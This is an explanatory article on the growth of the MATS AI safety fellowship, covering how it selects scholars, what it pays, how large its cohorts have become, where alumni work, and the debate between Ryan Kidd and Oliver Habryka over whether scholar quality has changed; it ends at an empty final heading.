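# The debate over MATS growing past 100 scholars per cohort

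## What is MATS, and how large have its cohorts become?

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a full-time research fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It pays participants, most of them new to the field, to work on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, or in London, under the supervision of established researchers. MATS calls the participants scholars (or "fellows" on its recent pages) and their supervisors mentors. The scholars in one round form a cohort. The programme began in late 2021 and incorporated as a nonprofit in 2024. MATS counted 631 alumni in its call for applications to the cohort that starts in January 2027.

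Many mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or at research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Some work on interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) or AI control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it has harmful aims). Others study policy, forecasting, computer security or biological threats. Applicants must be at least 18 but need no earlier experience in AI safety. MATS says it aims to relieve a shortage of people in security research and in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

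### From application to extension

Applicants to the Winter 2027 cohort had to submit a general application by 6 September 2026. At this stage, MATS asks for the applicant's background, two written answers of roughly 200 to 600 words and the names of two referees. Applicants also take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. They choose one or more of seven tracks, or broad research areas: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity.

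Applicants who get through on the Empirical track then take one or two standardised assessments of technical skill and "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the time. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Only those who do well enough can apply to streams, each of which is one mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants on the other tracks go straight to choosing streams. They may apply to as many as they like, and each stream sets its own questions, some of which call for a full research proposal. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant's account of the Autumn 2026 round, compares this stage to applying to college, except that MATS allowed only about a week for the tests, references and essays.

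Mentors read the applications to their streams in October and early November. Many also hold interviews or set work tests before ranking the applicants they want to supervise. Applicants rank streams too, and a matching process uses both rankings to decide the offers, which go out by mid-November.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has supervised about 60 scholars, opens applications for his well-known stream earlier than the other mentors do and puts his leading candidates through a trial. For Summer 2026, MATS (2025) announced a five-week online programme for about 32 people, from whom Nanda would select a smaller group for the full fellowship.

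During the main programme, scholars normally work 40 hours a week on their research, and most share an office, meals and housing. How they get a project depends on the stream. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, researchers in the Anthropic stream pitch projects at an opening session, scholars try some of them out for about a week, and from the second week each scholar works under the person who pitched the chosen project. Mentors in a cybersecurity benchmarks stream set the direction themselves, while one biosecurity mentor gives scholars wide latitude to define their own project. Scholars can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan projects and resolve obstacles.

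About halfway through the programme, each scholar writes a research plan. MATS expects it to cover the project's threat model (how AI could cause the harm the project addresses), its theory of change (how the work would make that harm less likely) and its intended outputs. The programme ends with a symposium where scholars present their results. At the Winter 2026 symposium, held on 28 March, every scholar contributed to the poster session and several teams gave talks. The categories that MATS (2026) listed add up to 54 posters for 87 scholars, so many projects must have been joint work. Interpretability was the largest category, with 17 posters, followed by oversight and control with 13. One security project produced an AI agent that entered more than 30 real hacking competitions and beat most of the human teams.

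Scholars can apply for an extension, which funds a further 6 to 12 months of research. Acceptance depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their milestone work from the main programme. MATS (2026) reports that about three quarters of scholars continue, and estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time scholars spend in the programme. In spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants to the extension, and those 36 also had to secure their own funding, usually from one of two grantmakers. MATS now arranges the funding.

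### Who chooses whom

MATS chooses its mentors, who then largely choose the scholars. It relies on outside advice to select mentors because its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety. Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* explains how this worked for Winter 2024-25, when 87 researchers applied to be mentors and requested a total of 223 scholars, though MATS had only about 80 places. (Kidd is one of MATS's two co-executive directors.) MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and got the 12 who were available. They came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of large AI companies, policy think-tanks and grantmaking organisations. At least three advisors reviewed each application, except for one that arrived late.

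As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants whom its advisors rated 7 out of 10 or higher on average, and added some applicants rated between 5 and 7 to vary the research. It also used the advisors' ratings to help decide how many scholars each mentor could take. For returning mentors, it consulted its research managers and the mentor's former scholars too. MATS at first kept the advisors' names private, by analogy with anonymous peer review. A reader objected that summary statistics about the advisors gave outsiders very little to check, and MATS later published some of the names.

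These decisions largely determine what the scholars work on. In that round, MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied, and relatively many of those working on evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) or on oversight and control.

Mentors have had somewhat less control over admissions since then. For Summer 2025, MATS told candidates that each mentor would review their applications independently. Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a central review, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's own website. According to the analysis, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against set criteria. On the Empirical track, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. About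 600 people went forward to the mentors. The analysis is weak evidence for these details because it is unsigned, but the overall process it describes matches MATS's own account of Winter 2027 admissions, in which MATS narrows the field and mentors then choose from the remaining applicants.

### Stipend and compute

A Winter 2027 scholar receives a stipend of $6,400 a month, or $19,200 over 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend rises to $7,680 a month during the extension. The compute budget, which pays for processor time to train and run AI models, is up to $8,000 a month in non-technical streams and $16,000 in technical ones. MATS's application page lists a single compute figure of $24,000, equal to three months at the lower rate. MATS advertises the same $19,200 stipend and $24,000 compute budget for Summer 2027, which runs from 1 June to 20 August.

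These terms are more generous than they were a few months ago. According to MATS's announcement, the Summer 2026 package was a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute. Autumn 2026 scholars received $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for compute. When Kidd was raising money for the 2026 programmes, he estimated that each additional scholar would cost $40,800. Stipend and compute alone could now cost up to $43,200 per scholar in a non-technical stream and $67,200 in a technical one. Many scholars may not use their whole compute budget, but Kidd's estimate is probably too low for the cohorts now being recruited.

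### Cohort sizes since 2022

MATS's alumni survey records a programme in the winter of 2021-22, but MATS describes Summer 2022, with 31 scholars and 7 mentors, as its first full-scale programme. The next cohort was nearly twice as large, with 58 scholars in MATS's *Winter 2023*. Growth then almost stopped for a year, with 60 scholars in Summer 2023 and, according to MATS, 63 the following winter.

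Cohort size jumped again in Summer 2024, to about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, according to MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, a profile of one of that summer's scholars. The target for Winter 2024-25 was 80 scholars, and MATS (2025) later put that cohort and the one before it at roughly 80 to 90 each. MATS's *Summer 2025* records 98 scholars and 57 mentors, with the mentors chosen from 115 applicants.

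| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | Reported |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | Reported |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Reported |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | Reported |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | Reported |
| Winter 2024-25 | 80 to 90 | not given | Reported as a range |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | Reported |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | Reported |
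| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | Planned |
| Autumn 2026 | not given | not given | Ended 4 December 2026 |
| Winter 2027 | not given | not given | Starts 19 January 2027 |

No cohort with a reported size has reached 100 scholars. The case that MATS has passed 100 rests on Summer 2026, for which 120 was the planned size. The unsigned analysis mentions about 120 offers, but some people turn offers down.

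Alumni totals are better evidence of the Summer 2026 cohort's size. MATS counted 527 alumni when it advertised the Autumn 2026 cohort and 631 when it advertised Winter 2027, a rise of 104 that should mostly reflect the summer cohort. For the previous winter's cohort, which had 87 scholars, the total rose by 81, from 446 to 527. The increase therefore seems to be slightly smaller than the cohort, perhaps because people who take part twice are counted only once. If so, Summer 2026 very likely had more than 100 scholars, though perhaps not the full 120.

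### Three cohorts a year

Until 2026, MATS ran a winter and a summer cohort each year. Its first autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and MATS presented it as part of a shift to three fellowships a year. The autumn cohort lasted 10 weeks, while the cohorts before and after it each lasted 12.

Because of this change, cohort size is no longer a good guide to how fast MATS is growing. In his fundraising appeal, Kidd said MATS supported 100 scholars twice a year, and that he wanted to add an autumn round and expand the summer and winter rounds to 120 each. If all three rounds had 120 scholars, each cohort would be 20% larger, but the yearly intake would rise by 80%, from 200 to 360. Even with cohorts held at 100, a third round would raise the yearly intake by 50%. Actual numbers may well be lower, since Winter 2026 had only 87 scholars and MATS has given no figure for the autumn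 or for Winter 2027.

The extension also adds to the number of people MATS supports at any given time, which is well above the size of its newest cohort. A Summer 2026 scholar who began a six-month extension in September would still be working throughout the autumn programme and when the Winter 2027 cohort arrived.

Kidd and his colleagues defend the expansion by arguing that AI safety is short of researchers and that admission standards have risen. Their most prominent critic is Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Habryka thinks the typical scholar has become weaker as the cohorts have grown, and other critics object to the choice of mentors or to the programme's influence on the field. The debate is also about whether AI safety needs this many new researchers this quickly, and whether mentoring and management have kept up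 with the numbers.

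## Why did MATS grow, and what could faster growth do to the field?

Since Summer 2022, MATS has tried to "parallelize" AI safety by getting many people to work on many problems at once, as far as the supply of mentors and capable scholars allows. Its leaders expected very powerful AI fairly soon and thought the field had little time for slow, step-by-step work. In a comment explaining this policy, MATS conceded that rapid growth is risky and that more careful, sequential research would make sense if there were more time.

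That comment appeared under *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023), MATS's response to critics of fast-growing training programmes. Kidd called the critics' worries real and important and addressed three of them.

One concern was that MATS would train more researchers than the field could employ. Kidd answered that alumni create jobs as well as fill them. Three had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, and he expected more employers and funders to enter the field as interest in AI rose. He also counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment work there or gained skills for a later safety job. This measure makes it hard for the programme to fail. The point about creating jobs has held up fairly well. In *Apply to MATS 9.0*, its call for the Winter 2026 cohort, MATS reported that 10% of alumni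 who graduated before 2025 had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active.

Another worry was that MATS would bring people into machine learning who then went into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Kidd thought most scholars would have ended up in the industry anyway, since the typical scholar was a master's or PhD student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly in AI safety circles, required the knowledge taught in an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and paid less than an industry internship. Kidd also estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers do work that hardly matters and safety has more easy gains left. On that estimate, if 5 of 60 scholars went into capabilities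 work, the 55 who stayed in safety would offset 275 to 550 capabilities researchers. Kidd gave only those two brief reasons for the ratio, so it is little more than a guess.

MATS has since changed some of these barriers. Applicants now need no earlier experience in AI safety, so the knowledge requirement seems to have loosened. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd explains that MATS cut the stipend from $50 to $40 an hour before Summer 2023 to afford more scholars, then to $30 after 85% of the alumni it surveyed said they would accept that. Kidd defended paying less than technology companies as a way to select people who care about the mission. The Winter 2027 stipend works out to $40 an hour again.

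The remaining worry was that growth would fill the field with people who were naive or deferred too much to their seniors. Kidd noted that MATS asks scholars to "download but don't defer" when they learn how their mentors think. It also invites seminar speakers who disagree with each other, houses scholars from different streams together, and requires each scholar to write a research plan. Most of these measures address deference. Kidd wrote much less about naivety, the problem that a larger intake would most directly worsen.

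### Kidd's case for growing faster

Two and a half years later, Kidd was less sympathetic to the worry about dilution. His *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organisations or run training programmes. He disclosed a conflict of interest, since he does both, and called the post a set of hot takes with less support than he would like. He complained that grantmakers had held back young organisations. An influential 2022 memo had also argued that "mass movement building" would dilute the field's quality, but the leading AI companies had then doubled or tripled in size each year anyway.

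Kidd's main evidence is that applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from would-be scholars 1.8-fold, while "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 1.25-fold a year, it would become about 6 times larger in that time. Becoming 10 times larger would require growth of about 1.33-fold a year, and 100 times larger about 1.78-fold.

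The two ends of Kidd's range are therefore very different proposals. At its current growth rate, the field would reach 10 times its present size in a little over ten years, so the lower goal requires only a modest acceleration. The higher goal would take more than twenty years at that rate.

The gap between applications and deployed researchers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Applications reflect demand for places, and the same person can apply several times. The gap means the field is losing researchers only if many of the people MATS rejects could do the work. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could find nothing better.

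Kidd has also tried to estimate how many researchers the field needs. In one version, he assumed that making transformative AI safe would be as hard as the Apollo moon programme, which he put at 90,000 engineers and scientists working for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. He also assumed that AI assistants would make each safety researcher 30 times as productive and that the field would have about three years to use them. Dividing 810,000 by 30 and then by 3 gives 9,000 researchers. A commenter called Buck found the calculation "a bit too wacky to be that informative", partly because its assumptions came from forecasts that contradict each other. Another commenter, Garrett Baker, objected that it ignored research that has to happen in sequence, and compared it to expecting nine pregnant women to produce a baby in a month. He argued that a calculation that leaves this out will always show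 that the field has too few people. The omission is serious because MATS itself had accepted in 2023 that the choice between parallel and sequential work depends on how much time is left.

Kidd thinks growth need not lower the average quality of researchers, because most able people have never worked on AI safety. He also thinks growth would do more good overall even if the average did fall. If the field doubled and the average researcher became 30% less productive, total output would still rise by 40%. If the field grew tenfold, total output would rise unless average productivity fell by 90% or more.

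This arithmetic works only if newcomers do some good and existing researchers keep working as well as before. Kidd would protect the existing researchers by moderating forums and keeping standards high for grants and selective programmes such as MATS. Habryka doubts that filters stay effective as more people try to get through them. As a last resort, Kidd says, funders could slow growth by giving out less money.

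### "Eternal September"

One commenter on Kidd's post argued that when a field grows too fast, newcomers don't have time to absorb its knowledge and pass it on. The commenter called this problem "Eternal September", after an episode on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. A wave of new students arrived each September, and the regulars taught them how things worked. From 1993, newcomers arrived all year round and the regulars could no longer keep up.

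Nobody in the discussion estimated that rate. It is possible, though, to work out how inexperienced the field would be at each of the growth rates above, assuming that nobody leaves:

| Growth per year | Size after eight years | Under one year in the field | Under two years in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 6 times | 20% | 36% |
| 1.33-fold | 10 times | 25% | 44% |
| 1.78-fold | 100 times | 44% | 68% |

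If the field grew tenfold in eight years, its members would be only slightly less experienced on average than they are at the current growth rate. If it grew a hundredfold in that time, two thirds of its members would have joined within the past two years, which makes the commenter's worry seem much more plausible.

The same commenter thought Kidd underestimated the downsides of filtering. Skilled people have to spend time on it, and they miss more good candidates when they have more applicants to reject. A selective programme also depends on the groups where people learn before they apply. If those groups fill up with weaker members, promising newcomers have fewer good peers to learn from.

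Another commenter, who also works in field-building, was more optimistic. Investment banks, consultancies and trading firms attract crowds of applicants who try to game the selection, and they still seem to do fine. This commenter thought that AI safety might have to accept some loss of trust in order to grow, but conceded that the field is worse than those industries at finding out whether someone's work is useful. That difference weakens the comparison, because a firm that can measure results can correct its hiring mistakes.

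Applied to MATS, the objection is partly an argument for the programme. Newcomers will enter the field with or without MATS, and a scholar who works with an experienced researcher for months should learn more than someone who arrives alone. That benefit depends on the supply of good mentors growing with the cohorts.

### Recruits who end up doing harm

Another objection is that some recruits may make the problem worse. A commenter who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recruit between 2018 and 2020 gave an example from its AIRCS workshops, which introduced programmers to the risks of AI. The participant this commenter most clearly influenced seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it in late 2025.

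The commenter called this "paradoxical impact" and thought it common. A recruiter may spend a few hours with someone who then spends decades in the resulting career, so the recruiter has great influence but little idea where it will lead. The people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most confused. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that persuading someone to care about AI risk doesn't guarantee what they will do next. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

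Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, and that very few work at OpenAI. But he agreed that people in AI safety had a higher opinion of OpenAI when the workshops ran, and that they may come to regret that alumni are joining some companies now. He was willing to accept that some recruits will do counterproductive work because he thinks the field cannot solve alignment in time without growing.

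Habryka's objection also covers alumni who work on safety inside AI companies. He argued that these jobs have pressured large numbers of people to understate how dangerous AI is, and that "scaling the field" mostly puts more people in that position. Kidd disagreed. He thinks Anthropic's safety work has real value and would like more people to do it. Jeremy, another commenter, worried more about wasted effort than harm. He thought it was very hard to keep recruits on the right problem because they drift towards easier, ultimately useless ones. But he also called MATS the most impressively run organisation he had encountered.

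### Where alumni work

MATS has published several figures on its alumni's careers, and each covers a different group:

| Finding | Date | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% working on capabilities | 2024 | About 70 survey respondents who finished before Winter 2023-24 |
| 80% working in AI safety or security | 2025 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 |
| 22% doing safety work at for-profit companies | November 2025 | All alumni |
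| About 2% working on capabilities at frontier labs | November 2025 | All alumni, by Kidd's estimate |
| 8 safety roles for each capabilities role | Later, undated | Alumni in MATS's long-term career data |
| 75% working in AI alignment, transparency and security | November 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 |

The fall from 80% to 75% may not mean that more people are leaving the field, because MATS included more recent alumni in the newer figure and described the work differently. If 75% of the 446 alumni at the end of 2025 were working in the field, that would be about 335 people.

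The figures for capabilities work are harder to reconcile. If 80% of alumni work in safety and 2% on capabilities, the ratio is 40 to 1. A later forum comment on MATS's behalf gave a ratio of 8 to 1, which would put about 10% in capabilities roles. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, since the 2% covers only frontier labs and the later ratio may include other companies. The 2024 survey adds little because it is based on so few people. MATS listed three alumni in capabilities work, but two replied too late to count towards the published percentage.

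*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside analysis by Christopher Clay, covers 647 online profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety and that 4.5% worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Both numbers are rough because he judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

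Even a ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher favours MATS if safety work is useful, unless each capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as each safety researcher does good. The same forum comment suggested that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 in capabilities, a far more favourable ratio than Kidd's 5 to 10 in 2023. Habryka would reject the calculation because he doubts that much of the safety work is useful.

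These figures don't show what the alumni would have done without MATS. Kidd has said that the programme puts "acceleration over conversion", meaning it mainly helps people who already want to work on AI safety get good at it sooner. If a scholar would have entered the field a year later anyway, MATS has added a year of work, perhaps better work, rather than a whole career. Similarly, if about 80% of people from all nine fellowships stay in AI safety, as Clay found, that may mostly reflect who applies.

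Alumni accounts suggest that MATS's effect varies a great deal. In MATS's alumni survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme, while the founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, said its influence was "very hard to say". When 123 respondents to a 2025 survey, described in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, were asked how MATS had helped, better research or technical skills came up 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. A résumé or reference can win someone a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, so some of what helps scholars may not benefit the field. According to the unsigned analysis, successful alumni were also more likely to reply. Following up applicants who only just missed a place would give much better evidence.

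### Charitable money and rich employers

Charitable grants have paid for much of this growth. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records two grants totalling $2,381,609 in May 2024, for the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 cohorts. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2,321,550 for research projects during the winter cohort. Together that makes at least $4.7 million for the two cohorts.

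A commenter on Kidd's post asked why scarce charitable money should make hiring easier for extremely rich AI companies. Among MATS alumni, 22% do safety work at for-profit companies. If the same share of new scholars did so, training those 22 out of every 100 would cost about $900,000, at Kidd's estimate of $40,800 for each additional scholar. Some of these companies are small safety start-ups, so less than that would benefit the rich ones. Whether the money is wasted depends on whether the rich companies would otherwise have hired equally good people for the same safety roles.

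The commenter also suspected that the companies' influence goes beyond hiring. AI safety nonprofits have no customers to judge their work, so they tend to follow their funders, the AI companies and opinion in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kidd answered that MATS deliberately picks some mentors for variety, includes people who disagree with each other on its selection committee and requires them to declare conflicts of interest. He expected a larger programme to be even more varied. This reasonably answers the worry about influence, but he did not explain why the companies should not pay to train the people they hire.

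## Have the scholars become stronger or weaker as cohorts grew?

Kidd's case for growth depends on selective programmes such as MATS keeping standards high as more people enter the field. In November 2025, in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka told Kidd that this wouldn't work. They were soon arguing about whether MATS scholars had been getting better or worse.

### A market for lemons

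Habryka's objection draws on the economics of "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a price in between. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so the cars left on the market get worse. Habryka thinks the same reasoning applies to grants and fellowships, where applicants know more about their own ability and motives than the selectors do. When a place brings money and prestige, more people try to look like good candidates, which makes the signs selectors rely on less informative.

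Habryka also expects some rejected applicants to feel that the field owes them its resources and, in the worst case, to try to weaken its judgement so that they can get in. Habryka's example was elite universities, where a wider intake has brought pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

Kidd replied that he had done a lot of selection, at MATS and elsewhere, and had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards, though he said it might come with time. He added that admissions pressure had not ruined universities. This answers only part of the objection, because applicants who successfully game a test have no reason to complain about it.

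If MATS were a true lemons market, good candidates would stop applying. The little evidence on this comes from 31 unsigned analyses of MATS admissions, summarised in *MATS fellow selection* (2026). The analyses seem to draw on MATS's internal records, but the analyses contain mistakes. A table in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share of applicants at doctoral level rising from 20% in Summer 2024 to 28% in Winter 2026, which gives no sign that well-qualified people were leaving the pool. The share then falls to 8% for Summer 2026, but the categories for that round add up to only 75%. The accompanying text also describes the share of applicants at bachelor's level as growing, but in the table it falls from 44% to 35%.

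Better filters exist, but they take a lot of time and effort. On the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd described Nanda's ten-hour work test as a lot of effort but extremely good at finding strong people. In one round of Nanda's online trial, about 32 candidates competed for about 8 places, and the last two weeks were full-time, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*. The 24 or so unsuccessful candidates therefore spent about 48 full-time weeks on it between them, plus three part-time weeks each, though they got some training in return. In an earlier round, 14 people joined the trial knowing they could not go any further.

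### Has the bar risen?

In the same reply, Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished, and replied that it was "very very obvious" that the quality of the median participant had fallen continuously over the last few cohorts. Habryka had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it as a tradeoff for growth. Habryka wrote that half of the participants couldn't really explain by the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent). Habryka allowed that recent participants might be better machine learning researchers than earlier ones, but thought they contributed less to the field.

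Kidd defended his claim with acceptance rates, mentors' ratings of scholars, coding-test scores and the jobs scholars went on to get. He gave numbers only for the acceptance rates, and said he had no plots ready for the rest. With MATS's figures for other cohorts added, the rates are:

| Cohort | Acceptance rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 33% | Kidd's figure |
| Summer 2023 | 15% | 69 of 461 applicants, 60 of whom reached the research phase |
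| Winter 2023-24 | 15% | 63 of 429 applicants |
| Summer 2025 | 4.3% | First-stage applicants; about 7% of those who finished every stage |
| Summer 2026 | about 5% | About 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants |

A falling acceptance rate shows that more people are competing for each place, but it means better scholars only if the applicants are about as good as before and MATS can tell which are best. Habryka pointed out that the lemons argument also predicts a falling rate, since a programme that attracts more status-seekers will reject more people. When another commenter made a similar point, Kidd said he had not meant the rates as counter-evidence on their own. The rate may also have stopped falling, since the estimate for Summer 2026 is slightly higher than Kidd's for the previous summer, although the two may count applicants differently.

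Higher average coding scores are also weak evidence that scholars have become better researchers. MATS first used tests from the company CodeSignal in Winter 2023-24, so the scores cannot cover four years. A programme that selects people partly on a test will tend to admit people who do well on it. In that first round, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that in the next three cohorts it examined, from Winter 2024-25 to Winter 2026, the test helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The test may still be useful, because once MATS has removed the weaker programmers, the remaining scores may be too similar to predict much about those ratings.

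Mentor ratings should be more informative, but they don't clearly support either side. Kidd said they had consistently increased. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the average stayed between 7.0 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026, and that mentors gave about 25% to 35% of scholars an 8 or higher. Older figures look similar, although MATS asked different questions. In Winter 2023-24, mentors' average ratings for technical depth, breadth of knowledge, research taste and theory of change ranged from 6.9 to 7.4. When MATS asked how strongly mentors wanted a scholar's research to continue, the average was 8.1 in both Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24.

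So the published ratings show neither the steady rise Kidd described nor the steady fall Habryka described. Scholars could still have become stronger or weaker without the ratings changing to match. Mentors probably judge scholars against what they have come to expect, so a stronger cohort might get the same ratings as a weaker one. The mentors have also changed. Habryka guessed that ratings had gone up because more mentors now wanted "basically just ML skill", and Kidd agreed that this was basically right but called it "a feature, not a bug". Comparing the ratings the same mentors gave in different years would be a better test. Habryka asked whether Kidd had such a breakdown, and Kidd didn't provide one.

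Job placements have a similar weakness as evidence. They show that employers want the scholars, but the employers with the most money are AI companies looking for machine learning researchers, and Habryka thinks this demand has distorted MATS's selection.

Publications give Kidd slightly more support. When the groups in the same analysis are combined, about 65% of the listed alumni from Winter 2023-24 had at least one publication, compared with about 76% from Summer 2024 and 77% from Winter 2024-25, even though the later cohorts had less time to publish. Newer cohorts have lower rates, but it is too early to judge them. Experiments may be easier to publish than theory, so the increase could partly reflect a shift toward experimental work.

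### What scholars know about the risk

Kidd said that, in his experience, Habryka was wrong about half of the scholars. He conceded that the average scholar spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about AI strategy, than three years earlier, but he thought this was good. He attributed what Habryka had noticed to a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors. That shift could have happened in a small programme too, so even if Habryka is right about the scholars, growth may not be the cause.

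Nobody seems to have tested whether scholars can explain the risk from AI, but older records suggest that earlier cohorts also had limited interest in the big picture. In Summer 2023, when the programme was much smaller, about a quarter of scholars attended none of the four discussion sessions for an alignment course, and about 15% attended all four. They also tended to lose the most marks on the parts of their research plans that explained how AI could cause harm and how their work would help. The following winter, MATS ran seven weekly discussions on AI strategy. The median scholar went to four, and 51% wanted fewer. MATS then decided to make the discussions opt-in.

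There is less data on scholars' motivation. In Winter 2023-24, mentors gave the median scholar 8 out of 10 for "value alignment", roughly how committed the scholar was to reducing AI risk, and gave 85% of scholars at least a 6. A 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. A critic objected that many of these mentors worked at or closely with the leading AI companies, and so had made the career choice that worried the critic. MATS replied that mentors at those companies had given lower marks, an average of 7.3 compared with 8.0 from other mentors, probably both because they were stricter and because their scholars were less committed.

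Mentors still rate scholars on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. But *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in these four ratings. A mentor who is pleased with a scholar's experiments will probably rate the scholar higher on commitment too. The ratings therefore can't show whether MATS has gained technical skill at the expense of concern about existential risk, as Habryka fears.

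A MATS mentor who joined the discussion cared less about whether technical researchers worried about existential risk than about whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. The mentor saw little of that desire at the latest poster session, where most projects seemed "shallow". The mentor partly blamed incentives, because scholars' careers benefit most from projects that outsiders can easily judge. For a recent cohort, the mentor had chosen people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme. Habryka, who had mainly been thinking about whom to hire for an organisation with a mission, then softened a little and reported feeling "a lot less strongly" that everyone in the field needed to care about existential risk.

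### Two summers compared

Simon Lermen was a scholar in both Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 and compared the two cohorts in the comments on Kidd's post. He met excellent people in 2025 but guessed that quality had gone down slightly. A few people in the 2023 cohort had greatly impressed him, and he saw less of that in 2025. He also remembered more "very incompetent people" in 2023 than in 2025.

On existential risk, Lermen thought Habryka's claim was "sadly somewhat true". Some of the 2025 scholars he talked to weren't particularly concerned about it or seemed never to have thought about it. He believed most were very concerned, but when asked how large that majority was, he put it closer to 55% than 80%. In a poll he ran, a significant minority had pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the danger of AI. His account is valuable because few people have seen two cohorts from the inside,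 but he knew only some of the scholars in each, and he had two more years of experience when he judged the second.

Another commenter's suggested explanation is that the early cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like MATS. On this account, most of them have now applied, so a larger programme has to recruit people who became interested more recently. Unlike the change of mentors, this would be a real effect of growth.

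Lermen remembers fewer very weak scholars and fewer outstanding ones, which may also explain why Kidd and Habryka disagree so sharply about the same programme. Kidd's "bar" is the minimum standard for getting in, while Habryka was talking about the median. The minimum can rise while the median falls if the cohort loses people at both ends.

### The average and the exceptional

A cohort's strongest scholars may matter more than its minimum or median. One commenter suggested that the early scholars were slightly worse on average but varied more, so the early cohorts produced more people at the very top and had more impact overall. The commenter called this about 80% armchair reasoning. MATS similarly expects most of its impact to come from its most promising applicants, and Kidd said in the podcast interview that MATS picks "the best people" rather than those it could improve the most.

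An example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose each scholar's ability is a single number. A small cohort has 30 scholars from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a spread, or standard deviation, of 1.5. A large cohort has 100 scholars with a higher mean, 0.3, and a spread of 1. The expected number of scholars above each level is:

| Ability above | Small cohort of 30 | Large cohort of 100 |
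|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The large cohort is better on average and has more very good scholars, but the small one is about twice as likely to produce someone exceptional. If the field's progress depends on a few such people, MATS could do less good even as every average it measures improves.

However, this result depends heavily on the assumed spread of ability, which nobody has measured in any MATS cohort. If the large cohort's spread were 1.1 instead of 1, it would have about 0.7 scholars above 3, as many as the small one. Adding places also doesn't exclude anyone who would have got in before. Growth would reduce the number of exceptional scholars only if MATS started overlooking them, discouraged them from applying or helped them less once they arrived.

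### Is execution or understanding scarcer?

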